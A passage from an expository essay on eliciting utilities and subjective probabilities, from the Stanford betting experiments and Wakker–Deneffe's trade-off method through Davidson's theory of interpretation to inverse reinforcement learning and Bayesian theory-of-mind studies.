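| "d or f" and "b or c" | 1.2 + 0.6u(f) = −1 | u(f) = −3.67 | −5 |
| "g or f" and "b or a" | 0.4u(g) − 2.2 = −0.2 | u(g) = 5 | 5 |

The recorded utilities run from −5 to 5 in equal steps. Her actual utilities are −3.67, −2.33, −1, 1, 3 and 5, so the two lowest steps are only two-thirds as large as the others. Losses count for more in her gambles, so a smaller loss offsets a given win. The team would have mistaken this extra weight for a feature of her utility.

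If her utility were linear, c and f would be losses of about 10.7 and 17.3 cents, instead of 14 and 24. Both amounts are within the bounds the team found for Subject 1, so weighting could have produced what looked like caution about losses in his utility curve. Weighting alone does not explain his results for wins, because it would leave d at 16 cents and g at 26, while his d was between 11 and 12 cents and his g between 14 and 18.

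### What the Stanford checks could catch

The team's four cross-checks were a partial defence. She passes three of them and fails the last:

| Check | Value of the first gamble | Value of the second gamble | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "b or f" and "a or c" | 0.4 − 2.2 = −1.8 | −0.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 | Pass |
| "g or f" and "d or c" | 2 − 2.2 = −0.2 | 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 | Pass |
| "g or c" and "d or a" | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 | Pass |
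| "g or a" and "d or b" | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 | Fail |

In the first three checks, the worse prizes differ by one of the steps below a. The weighting has already shortened these steps by just enough to make the gambles balance. In the last check, the worse prizes are a and b, which the team fixed in advance, and the step between them is full size.

To make the two gambles in the last check equally good, we would have to raise the better prize in the first one from a utility of 5 to 6, or from 26 to 31 cents if utility is linear. Whether the team would have noticed this 5-cent gap depends on how precisely they had measured g. For Subject 8, whose choices fitted linear utility, the bounds for g were 5 cents apart, so the gap would have been near the limit of what they could detect. For Subject 7, the bounds were 13 cents apart. Subject 1's bounds were only 4 cents apart, but his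 utility rose quickly over the larger wins, so the gap would have been only 2 or 3 cents. With a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.4, the gap would have been only about 2 cents even for a student with linear utility.

The fifteen students who passed are therefore some evidence against strong weighting of this kind, but little against mild weighting. Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, also allows different weights for gains and losses. The checks would have to be worked out again for that theory, since most of the Stanford gambles combined a gain with a loss.

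Weighting does have one surprising advantage, which Baccelli discusses in his 2019 article. It can make event-dependent utility easier to rule out. Suppose we try to redescribe someone's choices by multiplying her utilities by α when E happens and by β when it doesn't. To keep the value of each gamble the same, we have to divide her weights for E and not-E by α and β, and the results must still add up to 1. For someone who always gives each event a weight of one half, this requires only that

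0.5/α + 0.5/β = 1,

which has infinitely many solutions. But the woman gives E a weight of 0.4 when it brings the better prize and 0.6 when it brings the worse one, so we need both

0.4/α + 0.6/β = 1 and 0.6/α + 0.4/β = 1.

The only solution is α = β = 1, so her utilities don't depend on E. Drèze had used the same principle in 1961 for people who can influence which event happens, since their probabilities also change with the gamble. The argument assumes that the multipliers are the same for every gamble. It also gives us her weights, which combine her beliefs with her caution, so we still have to separate the two.

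### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed a way to find equal steps in utility without an event that the person thinks is 50% likely. The method works with any event she thinks is possible but not certain, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how likely she thinks it is.

The experimenter fixes two reference outcomes, r and a better one, R, and a starting outcome x₀. He then finds the outcome x₁ that makes her indifferent between these gambles:

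- x₁ if A happens, r if not
- x₀ if A happens, R if not

Next he replaces x₀ with x₁ and finds the outcome x₂ that makes her indifferent again. If p is her subjective probability for A, the two indifferences mean that

p × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)]

p × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so the step from x₀ to x₁ equals the step from x₁ to x₂, whatever p is. He can keep marking off equal steps as long as there are suitable outcomes.

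The method also works for someone who weights prizes by rank. If r and R are both worse than x₀, the prize on A is always the better one, so its weight is the same in every question and can replace p without changing the result. For example, if r is 10, R is 80, x₀ is 100 and her utility is linear, she will name 170, 240 and 310 when she gives the better prize a weight of 0.5, and 205, 310 and 415 when she gives it 0.4. The steps are longer with a weight of 0.4, but they are still equal, so the experimenter correctly concludes that her utility is linear. Weighting distorted the Stanford method because that method balanced steps between better prizes against steps between worse ones.

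Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. They had only vague information about which disease was more likely. With one disease, the usual operation would give them 5 more years of life and the new operation would give them 2. With the other disease, the usual operation would give them 6 years, and they had to say how many years the new operation would have to offer for the two operations to be equally good overall. Their answer then replaced the 6 in the next question.

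Wakker and Deneffe analysed the answers of 41 people. On average, the outcomes equally spaced in utility were 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Each step was longer than the one before, so an extra year added less utility when life was already longer.

They then asked the same people to find halfway points by the older method, naming the number of years for certain that was as good as an even chance of two other outcomes. If people maximized expected utility, both methods would have given the same halfway point between the shortest and longest lives. The trade-off method gave 17.0 years and the even gamble gave 15.2. Linear interpolation puts 15.2 years at about 0.42 on the trade-off scale, which runs from 0 to 1. If that scale is right, the average person gave the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of about 0.42, close to the 0.4 in the example above.

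For each intermediate outcome, twenty of the subjects also stated what chance of the longest life would make a gamble equally good. Expected utility theory predicts answers of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but the averages were 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that the subjects may have focused more on the probabilities because their answers had to be probabilities.

In a second experiment, about investments whose returns depended on an election, the trade-off method and the even gambles gave similar results. The trade-off method put the halfway point in utility 47.5 percent of the way up the range of sums, and the even gambles put it at 46.2 percent. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people's utilities for money and for years of life were about equally curved over these ranges, and that people seemed more cautious about years because their choices about years departed further from expected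 utility theory.

All of these choices were hypothetical. The trade-off questions also always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference. Sixteen subjects answered the trade-off questions by adding the same amount each time, which may have been a convenient rule rather than their real preference. Since each answer is used in the next question, errors also build up, as they did at Stanford.

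The trade-off method can also detect some forms of event-dependent utility. The experimenter varies the prize on A to find equal steps in utility for when A happens, then varies the prize on not-A to find equal steps for when it doesn't. If the two series have different spacing, her utility depends on the event, as with the cautious husband. But he can't compare the size of a step in one series with that of a step in the other, so he still can't detect a multiplier. Wakker and Deneffe say that nobody can work out the person's probabilities in this case.

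Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues later extended the method in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* to test whether people have the same utilities when they know the probabilities as when they don't. The Stanford team had to assume something similar when they used utilities from bets on one die to interpret bets on another.

### Finding equally likely events by exchange

Other researchers have used the swap test to measure beliefs without measuring utility. Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, calls two events exchangeable for a person if she is indifferent to swapping the outcomes that depend on them. She must then think the events equally likely. Unlike the two events in Ramsey's test, exchangeable events needn't be opposites.

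We can measure probabilities other than one half by splitting events repeatedly, provided that the probabilities are additive. Suppose we want to know what a woman thinks about tomorrow's temperature. We look for a temperature at which she doesn't mind whether she wins a prize above it or below it, and find 18°C. We then split the lower half in the same way. If she is indifferent between winning the prize below 15°C and winning it between 15°C and 18°C, each of these events has a probability of one quarter, and splitting again gives eighths.

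Weighting by rank doesn't distort this test, because each comparison is between two bets that pay the same prize on different events and nothing otherwise. If a person thinks the two events equally likely and treats them alike, the events have equal weights, and we don't need to know what those weights are. At Stanford, an experimenter could have checked this way whether a student thought all four syllables on the four-sided die equally likely. If the student did, and his probabilities added up to 1, his subjective probability for ZEJ was 0.25. A lower figure calculated from his utilities would then have been a sign of weighting or error.

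Source dependence is a preference for betting on some kinds of events over others because of what one knows about how they come about. For example, someone may prefer betting on the weather at home to the weather abroad, even if she thinks both bets equally likely to win. Baillon found in an experiment that the method did not have this problem. In the temperature example, both sides of every comparison concern the same place, so a preference for betting on local weather can't favour either side.

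The method requires a chain of questions in which each answer determines the next. Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw, in *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*, designed a laboratory experiment based on the hypothesis that people who know about the chain will answer strategically and misstate their beliefs. The Stanford team also worried that students might answer strategically to get larger prizes.

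Olga Goldfayn-Frank, Pascal Kieren and Stefan Trautmann cited *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* in a 2024 working paper on using choices to measure inflation expectations. Inflation changes what a money prize will buy. Suppose a man thinks prices are equally likely to rise by 2 percent or by 10 percent over the next year, and we offer him a prize paid at the end of it. The prize will buy about 7 percent less if inflation is high. If his utility is linear in what he can buy, his bets will imply a probability of about 0.48 for high inflation instead of 0.5. We could correct this small error by adjusting the prize for inflation. We can't make the same correction for the husband, because no price index measures how much less he would enjoy money if his wife died.

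## Davidson's extension of the method to meaning

All of these methods require the subject to understand the offers. When the Stanford experimenter read out "win 5 cents on ZOJ, lose 5 cents on ZEJ", he assumed that the student took the words in their ordinary sense. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language can't assume this, and Davidson worked for two decades on how such an interpreter could come to understand the speaker.

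In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection, Davidson (2004) recalls that Suppes and the logician McKinsey taught him decision theory at Stanford in the early 1950s. He says that he then rediscovered Ramsey's way of separating belief from desire, and that Suppes saw its possibilities before he did.

### Three unknowns

Suppose we offer a stranger 10 cents if it rains, and she prefers a different bet. She may think rain unlikely, or she may not care about 10 cents. She may also have understood us to say "if it snows". Her choice depends on her beliefs, her desires and what the words mean to her.

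Davidson argues that the subject of a decision experiment is in effect choosing between sentences, and that the experimenter assumes he knows what they mean to the subject. Davidson says experimental results have repeatedly challenged this assumption. He gives no example there, but one may be Subject 4, the Stanford student who had some difficulty in English and whose utilities shifted on retesting. The student's taste for risk may have changed, or he may have understood the offers differently the second time.

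We can't settle the meanings of someone's words first and then measure her beliefs and desires, because we usually find out what she believes or wants in any detail by understanding what she says. We can't find out her beliefs first either, because we would have to describe them in words we can't yet match with hers. Davidson therefore wanted a single theory that would give her meanings, beliefs and desires from evidence that assumes none of them.

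### Assuming that the speaker is mostly right

He began with two of the unknowns, belief and meaning. Suppose a speaker agrees with a sentence whenever it is raining. The sentence may mean "It is raining" and she may be right each time, or it may mean "It is snowing" and she may be mistaking rain for snow. Her agreement fits both explanations, just as a person's accepting a bet fits many combinations of belief and desire.

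The philosopher W. V. Quine had proposed a solution, which philosophers call the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely like his own, so that she can probably recognize rain when she is standing in it. Davidson adopted this principle and compared the interpreter's problem with Ramsey's:

| | Ramsey | The interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Choices between gambles | Sentences the speaker holds true |
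| Two unknowns behind it | Belief and desire | Belief and meaning |
| What he fixes first | A belief of one half in one neutral proposition | Beliefs that are mostly true and consistent |
| What he can then find | Utilities | Meanings |
| What he finds last | Her other degrees of belief | Where she is mistaken |

Davidson's solution is less precise than Ramsey's, and he concedes that for meaning and belief "there is no such precise trick". Ramsey fixes one degree of belief exactly, and the person's choices show whether he has found a suitable proposition. Davidson's interpreter has to make a general assumption about many of a speaker's beliefs at once, and he can't check any of them until he knows what some of her sentences mean.

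Davidson says an interpreter should give more weight to agreement on things that both people can plainly see than on things they have to infer, and usually more to agreement on general regularities than on particular cases. The interpreter should also assume that the speaker's beliefs are logically consistent, at least up to a point. Davidson extends charity to desires in a passage from *A New Basis for Decision Theory* (1985), which Rabinowicz quotes in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*. The interpreter should assume that the speaker has needs and values that he shares, or can imagine sharing if he had her history.

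### Preferring one sentence true

However, an interpreter needs to know more than which sentences a speaker holds true. To understand her more theoretical words, he has to know what she counts as evidence for what, and for this he needs her degrees of belief. He can use decision theory to work these out, but only if he already understands the options she is choosing between.

Davidson avoided this problem by starting from a different attitude, preferring one sentence to be true rather than another. An interpreter who doesn't know what either of two sentences means could still record that a woman would rather the first were true. Davidson accepted that someone would have to devise a way to detect this attitude, but he thought a mistaken method would soon become obvious, because the theory would then give no intelligible results.

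Davidson couldn't use Ramsey's gambles at this stage. To recognize that a sentence offers a horse if a coin lands heads, the interpreter would have to know that the speaker connects the coin with the horse. The interpreter would also need to know that she doesn't care about the coin for its own sake. Davidson therefore turned to the Jeffrey-Bolker system, which uses preferences among propositions and needs neither gambles nor ethically neutral events. He replaced the propositions with sentences.

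### Finding the word for "not both"

Jeffrey's system applies to sentences only if we can tell which words mean "not", "and" and "or". Davidson looked for a single connective, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"), from which we can define all the others.

The search uses a fact about good and bad news. A tautology, such as "either it will rain or it won't", tells her nothing, so we can give it a utility of 0. If p is her degree of belief in a sentence s, then in Jeffrey's system

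p × u(s) + (1 − p) × u(not s) = 0.

So s and not-s can't both be good news. Either one is more desirable than a tautology and the other is less desirable, or both are exactly as desirable as a tautology.

Suppose the speaker often joins two sentences with the word "gav". She has a sentence A, which in fact means that she will win a week in Rome, and a sentence B, which means that her train will be late. We ask her to rank these and some longer sentences:

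| Sentence, from best to worst | Utility | Meaning, if "gav" means "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | She wins the week in Rome |
| B gav B | 2 | The train isn't late |
| A gav (A gav A) and B gav (B gav B) | 0 | Tautologies |
| A gav A | −2 | She doesn't win |
| B | −3 | The train is late |

The interpreter knows only the order in the first column. In that order, A is above the middle level and "A gav A" is below it, while B is below the middle level and "B gav B" is above it. If "gav" meant "and" or "or", "A gav A" would be as good as A. If it meant "if … then", "A gav A" and "B gav B" would both be tautologies and so equally good. If it meant "neither … nor", "A gav (A gav A)" would be a contradiction, which the theory does not rank.

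The pattern has to hold for all her sentences, not only these two. If it does, the interpreter can translate "A gav A" as "not A" and "(A gav B) gav (A gav B)" as "A and B", and define the other connectives in the same way.

Rabinowicz recounts that this was Davidson's third attempt. In a 1978 lecture, published in 1980 as *Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action*, Davidson tried to identify the connective "neither … nor". He relied on the rule that someone prefers one sentence to another exactly when she prefers the negation of the second to the negation of the first. This rule isn't generally true, and even if it were, it couldn't distinguish "neither … nor" from "not both".

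In 1979 Davidson tried the connective "either … or, but not both", assuming that the utility of a sentence formed with it always lies between the utilities of the two sentences it joins. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger showed him that this is false. Suppose a woman will receive exactly one of three equally likely presents: a pen worth 0 to her, a scarf worth 2 or a lamp worth 3. "Pen or scarf" is worth 1 and "pen or lamp" is worth 1.5. If exactly one of these two sentences is true, she gets the scarf or the lamp, which is worth 2.5, more than either sentence is worth.

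Rabinowicz finds gaps in the third attempt too. Davidson's stated conditions don't exclude "neither … nor", so Rabinowicz guarantees "A gav (A gav A)" a place in the ranking by requiring some sentence to be at least as good. Also, "gav" might mean something like "it is improbable that both", which isn't the right kind of logical connective. He thinks the interpreter can deal with this by treating "not both" as a hypothesis and giving it up if the agent's other preferences don't fit Jeffrey's system.

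### Utilities, probabilities and then meanings

Once the interpreter can recognize negation, he can begin to compare degrees of belief. Suppose the woman would be as pleased to get a pay rise as to win the week in Rome, but would be more disappointed to miss the pay rise. Then she must think the pay rise more likely, because missing something good is more disappointing when one expected to get it.

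With enough comparisons of this kind, Jeffrey's theory puts numbers on utilities and probabilities. If winning the trip has a utility of 6 and not winning it has a utility of −2, her degree of belief that she will win is

p = (0 − (−2)) / (6 − (−2)) = 2/8 = 0.25.

The same formula gives 0.4 for the late train. The interpreter now has a utility and a degree of belief for each of A and B, but does not yet know that they are about Rome and a train.

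For Davidson, finding the meanings requires a theory of truth for her language, of a kind that the logician Alfred Tarski had devised for formal languages. From a limited number of rules about words and ways of combining them, it states the conditions under which each of her sentences is true. The interpreter works towards it in stages:

- He looks for more logical words, such as "all", "some" and "is the same as". If she believes that a is the same thing as b and that a is heavy, she should also believe that b is heavy.
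- He looks for sentences whose probability changes with things they can both see. If her confidence in a sentence rises when the coffee is ready and falls when it isn't, he tentatively takes it to mean "The coffee is ready".
- He uses her conditional probabilities to interpret words that are further from observation. If he has translated one sentence as "There is a patter on the roof" and another as "It is raining", her confidence in the first should raise her confidence in the second.

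The last stage also helps him identify mistakes. If she points at a bull and uses a word he has translated as "cow", she may be wrong about the animal, or her word may cover bulls as well. Davidson suggests looking at how she connects that word with her word for "udder". If she takes back the first word when she notices that the animal has no udder, she was probably wrong about the animal.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this is not how linguists study new languages or how children learn their first. Davidson agreed, since real interpreters never have enough evidence of this kind and always have plenty of other kinds. He wanted to show that preferences between sentences, together with what prompts them, would in principle be enough to reveal what someone thinks and means.

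### What Davidson learned about testing a theory of choice

Davidson says that tests of decision theory seldom show perfect consistency, but don't show many absurd deviations either. There are often persuasive ways to explain the apparent deviations, he adds. He calls the question of whether anyone's choices satisfy the theory "very tricky", because the theory both describes how people choose and sets a standard for rational choice. If someone chooses inconsistently, the theory may be wrong about people, or the person may have made a mistake by their own standards.

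Davidson compares the theory with the measurement of length. When we assign lengths to rods, we assume that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If this failed even once, he says, the theory of length would be false. But we can only test it after choosing a way of comparing rods, so a failure may mean that the comparison was faulty. In the same way, a cycle in someone's preferences could mean that she has no consistent utilities or that the experimenter misunderstood one of her choices.

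The comparison ignores the fact that people change during the test. Measuring a rod doesn't normally alter its length, but Davidson and Marschak's students produced fewer cycles as the sessions went on, and some of the music students changed their minds about composers. Davidson acknowledges that the unified theory is static. It describes a person at one moment and doesn't explain how she takes in new information, although he hoped that work by Jeffrey and the philosopher Isaac Levi would help. An interpreter would need to learn a great many of her preferences, and some might change before the interpreter had learned them all.

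Experimenters can also choose favourable conditions, such as an event nobody cares about. An interpreter who wants to understand everything a person says can't limit himself in this way. Even so, Davidson thought the theory was roughly true of everyday choices. For example, people seldom risk their lives for a small reward, and they will pay a lot for a good chance of a large prize.

### The assumption of rationality

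The unified theory assumes much more rationality than the Stanford experiment, in which students only had to choose consistently between a few sums of money. It requires the speaker to be a perfect logician who assigns consistent probabilities to all her sentences and whose beliefs match her evidence.

Davidson accepts that nobody is perfectly consistent and that the formal theory has no room for inconsistency, so an interpreter has to allow for it when applying the theory to a real person. But he denies that the interpreter could do without the assumption of consistency altogether. If we translated someone's words in a way that made most of her beliefs incoherent, we would have no reason to think we had identified her beliefs at all.

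This is a good reason for assuming some rationality, but it makes the theory harder to test. The Stanford team had fixed the meaning of the offers in advance, so they could conclude that four of the nineteen students had failed. An interpreter whose speaker seems inconsistent can always try another translation, and may eventually find one that makes her consistent, whether or not it is right.

Davidson himself raises a further problem. We measure lengths with numbers, whose properties everyone agrees on, but we describe another person's thoughts with our own sentences and use our own standards to judge whether those thoughts make sense. We can't check those standards against other people's without using them again to understand those people. He thought this separates psychology from physics, though he didn't much mind whether anyone called the result a science.

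Davidson also held that no strict laws connect mental states with physical ones. Suppes, who had run the experiments with him, was not persuaded by the way Davidson argued for this. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) complains of Davidson's writings on the subject, "Nothing is proved in detail."

### The missing die

The unified theory has no equivalent of the Stanford die, which fixed one degree of belief before the team measured anything else. In Jeffrey's system, more than one set of probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences, and more than one set of meanings may then fit the same probabilities. Davidson replies that this is no more troubling than being able to weigh something in grams or ounces. If we change what we take someone's words to mean, we can compensate by changing what we take her to believe.

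However, switching between Jeffrey's descriptions, unlike switching from grams to ounces, can change which facts are evidence for which others. Suppose a woman's son and daughter are taking an exam. It is worth 1 to her if both pass, 0 if only one does and −1 if neither does. In the first description, she gives each of the four possible results a probability of 0.25, so her son's passing would not be evidence about whether her daughter passes.

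We can multiply each probability by 1 + u/2 and divide each utility by the same factor, as in the example of the letter, without changing the preferences. The probability that both pass is then 0.375, and the probability that only the son passes is 0.25. Her degree of belief that her daughter will pass is 0.625, but given that her son passes it is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. In this description she treats her son's success as slight evidence against her daughter's.

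Rabinowicz reports Levi's general proof of this. If two sentences are independent on one set of probabilities that fits the preferences, they are dependent on infinitely many other sets that fit. This is a problem for the last stage of interpretation, which relies on what the speaker counts as evidence. The interpreter could choose the description that makes the speaker most like himself, but he would then be using the assumption of agreement to settle her degrees of belief as well as the meanings of her words.

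### Too few sentences

Rabinowicz thinks there is a more serious technical problem. The theorem that Davidson borrows requires that, among the propositions a person ranks, every consistent proposition has a stronger one that is also consistent. It also requires that, for any set of these propositions, even an infinite one, the ranking includes a single proposition equivalent to their conjunction.

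No language can satisfy both conditions. If it has only finitely many sentences that differ in logical strength, some will be as strong as a consistent sentence can be. If it has infinitely many basic sentences, we can always make a sentence stronger by adding another basic sentence to it, but no sentence can specify whether each basic sentence is true, because it would have to be infinitely long. Jeffrey could assume that there are enough propositions, but Davidson needed sentences, because an interpreter can identify a sentence without knowing what it means.

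Rabinowicz allows that an approximate version of the theorem might be enough, since Davidson never expected interpretation to be exact. But someone would have to prove that the theorem still roughly holds for a language with too few sentences, and Rabinowicz says Davidson never took up the problem. The finite theory of 1956 had made a similar repair to Ramsey's theory.

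## Inferring beliefs and rewards together from behaviour

Davidson's interpreter knew which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, but someone who only watches another person's behaviour has less evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. A reward is a number for how much the agent gains from an action in a given situation, so it plays the role of utility in Ramsey's theory. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer specifies a reward and a computer program learns by trial and error to maximise it.

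In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and compare it with a branch of economics that works on the same problem. Engineers use the method when they can't easily write down the reward they want, such as one for cleaning a table. In the largest real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh distance and traffic against hills, safety and scenery.

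### The closed café

Suppose a woman walks to a café that is closed. She may want coffee and think the café is open, or she may just like the walk. An observer who assumes she knows it is closed will conclude that she likes the walk. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for learning how people travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs that the observer left out of the analysis.

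The alternative is to infer her reward and her belief together, using Bayes' rule:

P(reward, belief | actions) ∝ P(reward, belief) × P(actions | reward, belief).

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how likely we thought each combination of reward and belief was before we watched her. The second is how likely she would be to act as she did if that combination were true. To get the posterior, we multiply the two for every combination and then divide each product by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

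To calculate the second factor, we need a rule for how she chooses. Most of this work assumes that she usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but not always:

P(action) = exp(β × its expected reward) / the sum of the same expression for every available action.

We calculate the expected reward from her beliefs, not ours. The number β sets how reliably she chooses the action she thinks best. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes that action. With two options, her chance of choosing one over the other depends only on the difference between their expected rewards. Davidson and Marschak had used the same idea without committing to a formula.

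In the café example, suppose either that coffee is worth 4 to her and the walk is worth −1, or that coffee is worth nothing to her and the walk is worth 2. Her probability that the café is open is either 0.9 or 0.1. Staying at home is worth 0, β is 1, and we start by treating all four combinations of rewards and beliefs as equally likely. On the first day she walks to the café. On the second day she reads a notice that it is closed all week, and stays at home.

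| What she likes | Her first-day belief that the café is open | Expected reward of going | Chance that she goes | Posterior after the first day | Posterior after the second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Coffee | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| The walk | 0.9 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| The walk | 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

After the first day, there is a 42 percent chance that she likes coffee. An observer who assumed that she knew the café was closed would have put it at 23 percent. On the second day we know what she believes, so we can learn about her reward from her choice, and the chance that she likes coffee rises to 82 percent. Her second choice also raises the chance that she thought the café was probably open on the first day, from 59 to 68 percent.

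These numbers depend on the prior. If we had been 90 percent sure from the start that she thought the café was probably open, the first walk would have left the chance that she likes coffee at 50 percent. They also depend on β. If we doubled every reward and halved β, the probabilities of her actions would stay the same, so we can measure her rewards only relative to how erratically she chooses.

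Researchers can apply the same calculation to a long series of actions. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), a program lists every combination of goal and starting situation and weights each one by its prior probability. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of each new action given that combination. This version assumes the agent knows everything about her surroundings, so only the observer can be wrong about them.

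### The food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled how people judge what others believe and want as joint inference. In their experiment, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in one spot, and a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

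People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, though it never appears. Joint inference gives the same answer. He walked past the Korean truck, so he must have liked something else more and thought it likely enough to be there to justify the walk. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so he was hoping to find the Mexican one.

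In the model, each step gives the student a reward of −1, and eating at a truck gives him a reward between −20 and 100. The program considers a grid of possible rewards and initial beliefs. It updates the student's beliefs when he can see the hidden spot, and uses the noisy choice rule to calculate the probability of his path under each combination.

Sixteen people from an MIT subject pool watched animations of such paths. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the hidden spot before he set off. Across the completed paths, the model's answers correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a simpler model in which the student knows where every truck is, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.11.

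Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, report similar results for 73 scenarios, and compare the model with three alternatives:

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inference | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
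| A rule based on which way he moves | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The two papers appear to analyse the same experiment, so one probably doesn't independently confirm the other. Both describe 78 original scenarios and seventeen participants, six women and eleven men, one of whom the researchers excluded because he didn't understand the instructions.

The comparison also supports joint inference less strongly for beliefs than for desires. The movement rule, which doesn't include beliefs or desires, predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule's predictions fall mostly into two clusters with little variation within them. The rule also has ten weights that the researchers had to fit to the ratings.

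The 2017 paper includes a second experiment with 176 people recruited online. This time they knew that the student preferred Afghan food to Burmese, and Burmese to Colombian. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be open or closed. The participants saw only his path and had to work out which cart was in each of three places.

On one path he looks in the north, then in the west, and goes back to eat in the north. The Afghan cart must be in the west and closed, because otherwise he would have eaten there or gone on to look for it in the east. The Burmese cart is therefore in the north. The model's answers correlated at 0.91 with the participants' ratings, and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.63. People who know what someone wants can evidently infer a good deal about what he has seen from where he goes.

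However, the researchers invented the student, so there were no real beliefs or desires to recover. The experiments show that people's judgements resemble the model's output, but this doesn't make those judgements correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rationally others act.

### Learning a player's mistaken model

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to infer people's false beliefs in order to learn what they want. They studied beliefs about the effects of one's own actions, such as how a spacecraft responds to its controls. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes these beliefs are true.

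Suppose a player presses a button that moves him down. If we assume he knows this, we conclude that he wants to go down. But if we have already told him to reach a target on his left, he more likely thinks the button moves him left. Later, when we don't know his target, we can use what we learned about his belief to interpret the same mistake.

Reddy and colleagues first watch someone perform tasks with known goals and find the beliefs about the controls that make the person's actions most probable. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer the person's goals in new tasks.

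One training task isn't enough to infer what a player believes the buttons do. If the only target is on the left, we can explain anything he does by supposing that he thinks every button takes him straight to it. This explanation fails with several targets, because the same belief about each button has to explain his actions in every task. We can also assume that he expects each button to do something that some button really does.

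One test of the method used simulated users who had the four directions mixed up as they moved around a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. The program recovered their beliefs more accurately when it had data from more tasks, and when a user was confused in the same way everywhere rather than differently from square to square. In another simulation, the user thought that the keys controlled his speed when they really controlled his acceleration. The program correctly inferred that he believed there was no inertia.

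The researchers then used the grid to infer unknown rewards. A standard method failed when they assumed the user understood the controls, but succeeded when they gave it the user's recovered beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than recovering the beliefs first. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had already proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it.

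Finally, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game where the player must land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing. Their play made most sense if they thought the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then worked out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, and chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

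This shows that the recovered model was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players believed it. Someone with slow reactions might fly the same way while knowing exactly how fast the game is. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people who understand a system may still plan with a simpler version of it because planning is hard. The study with real people tested only the assistance, and the researchers inferred unknown rewards only for simulated users, whose beliefs they had chosen.

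### When behaviour can settle both

Theorists have since tried to work out exactly what an observer can learn from behaviour, even with unlimited data. Rawat and Rust explain why this is difficult by counting unknowns. If an agent can be in ten situations and has three possible actions in each, knowing how often she takes each action in each situation gives us 20 independent numbers, since the three frequencies for each situation add up to 1. But there are 30 rewards to find, and her beliefs about where each action leads add another 270 unknowns.

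Economists often remove those 270 by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. Mosteller and Nogee did much the same when they used the true odds of their dice. The closed café is an example of what can go wrong when beliefs are assumed.

Even with correct beliefs, behaviour doesn't determine the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the proof that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the woman doesn't care how soon she gets rewards, and we add 3 to the reward for every action that takes her into a park and subtract 3 from the reward for every action that takes her out. Any route through the park gains 3 and then loses 3, so she has no reason to change her route.

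As Rawat and Rust point out, two sets of rewards that fit past behaviour equally well can give different predictions for a new environment. Suppose the council reroutes a path that used to enter the park, so that it now goes round the outside. Under the altered rewards, taking this path still brings the extra 3, but she never loses it again by leaving the park. A prediction based on those rewards would therefore overestimate how much she will use the path.

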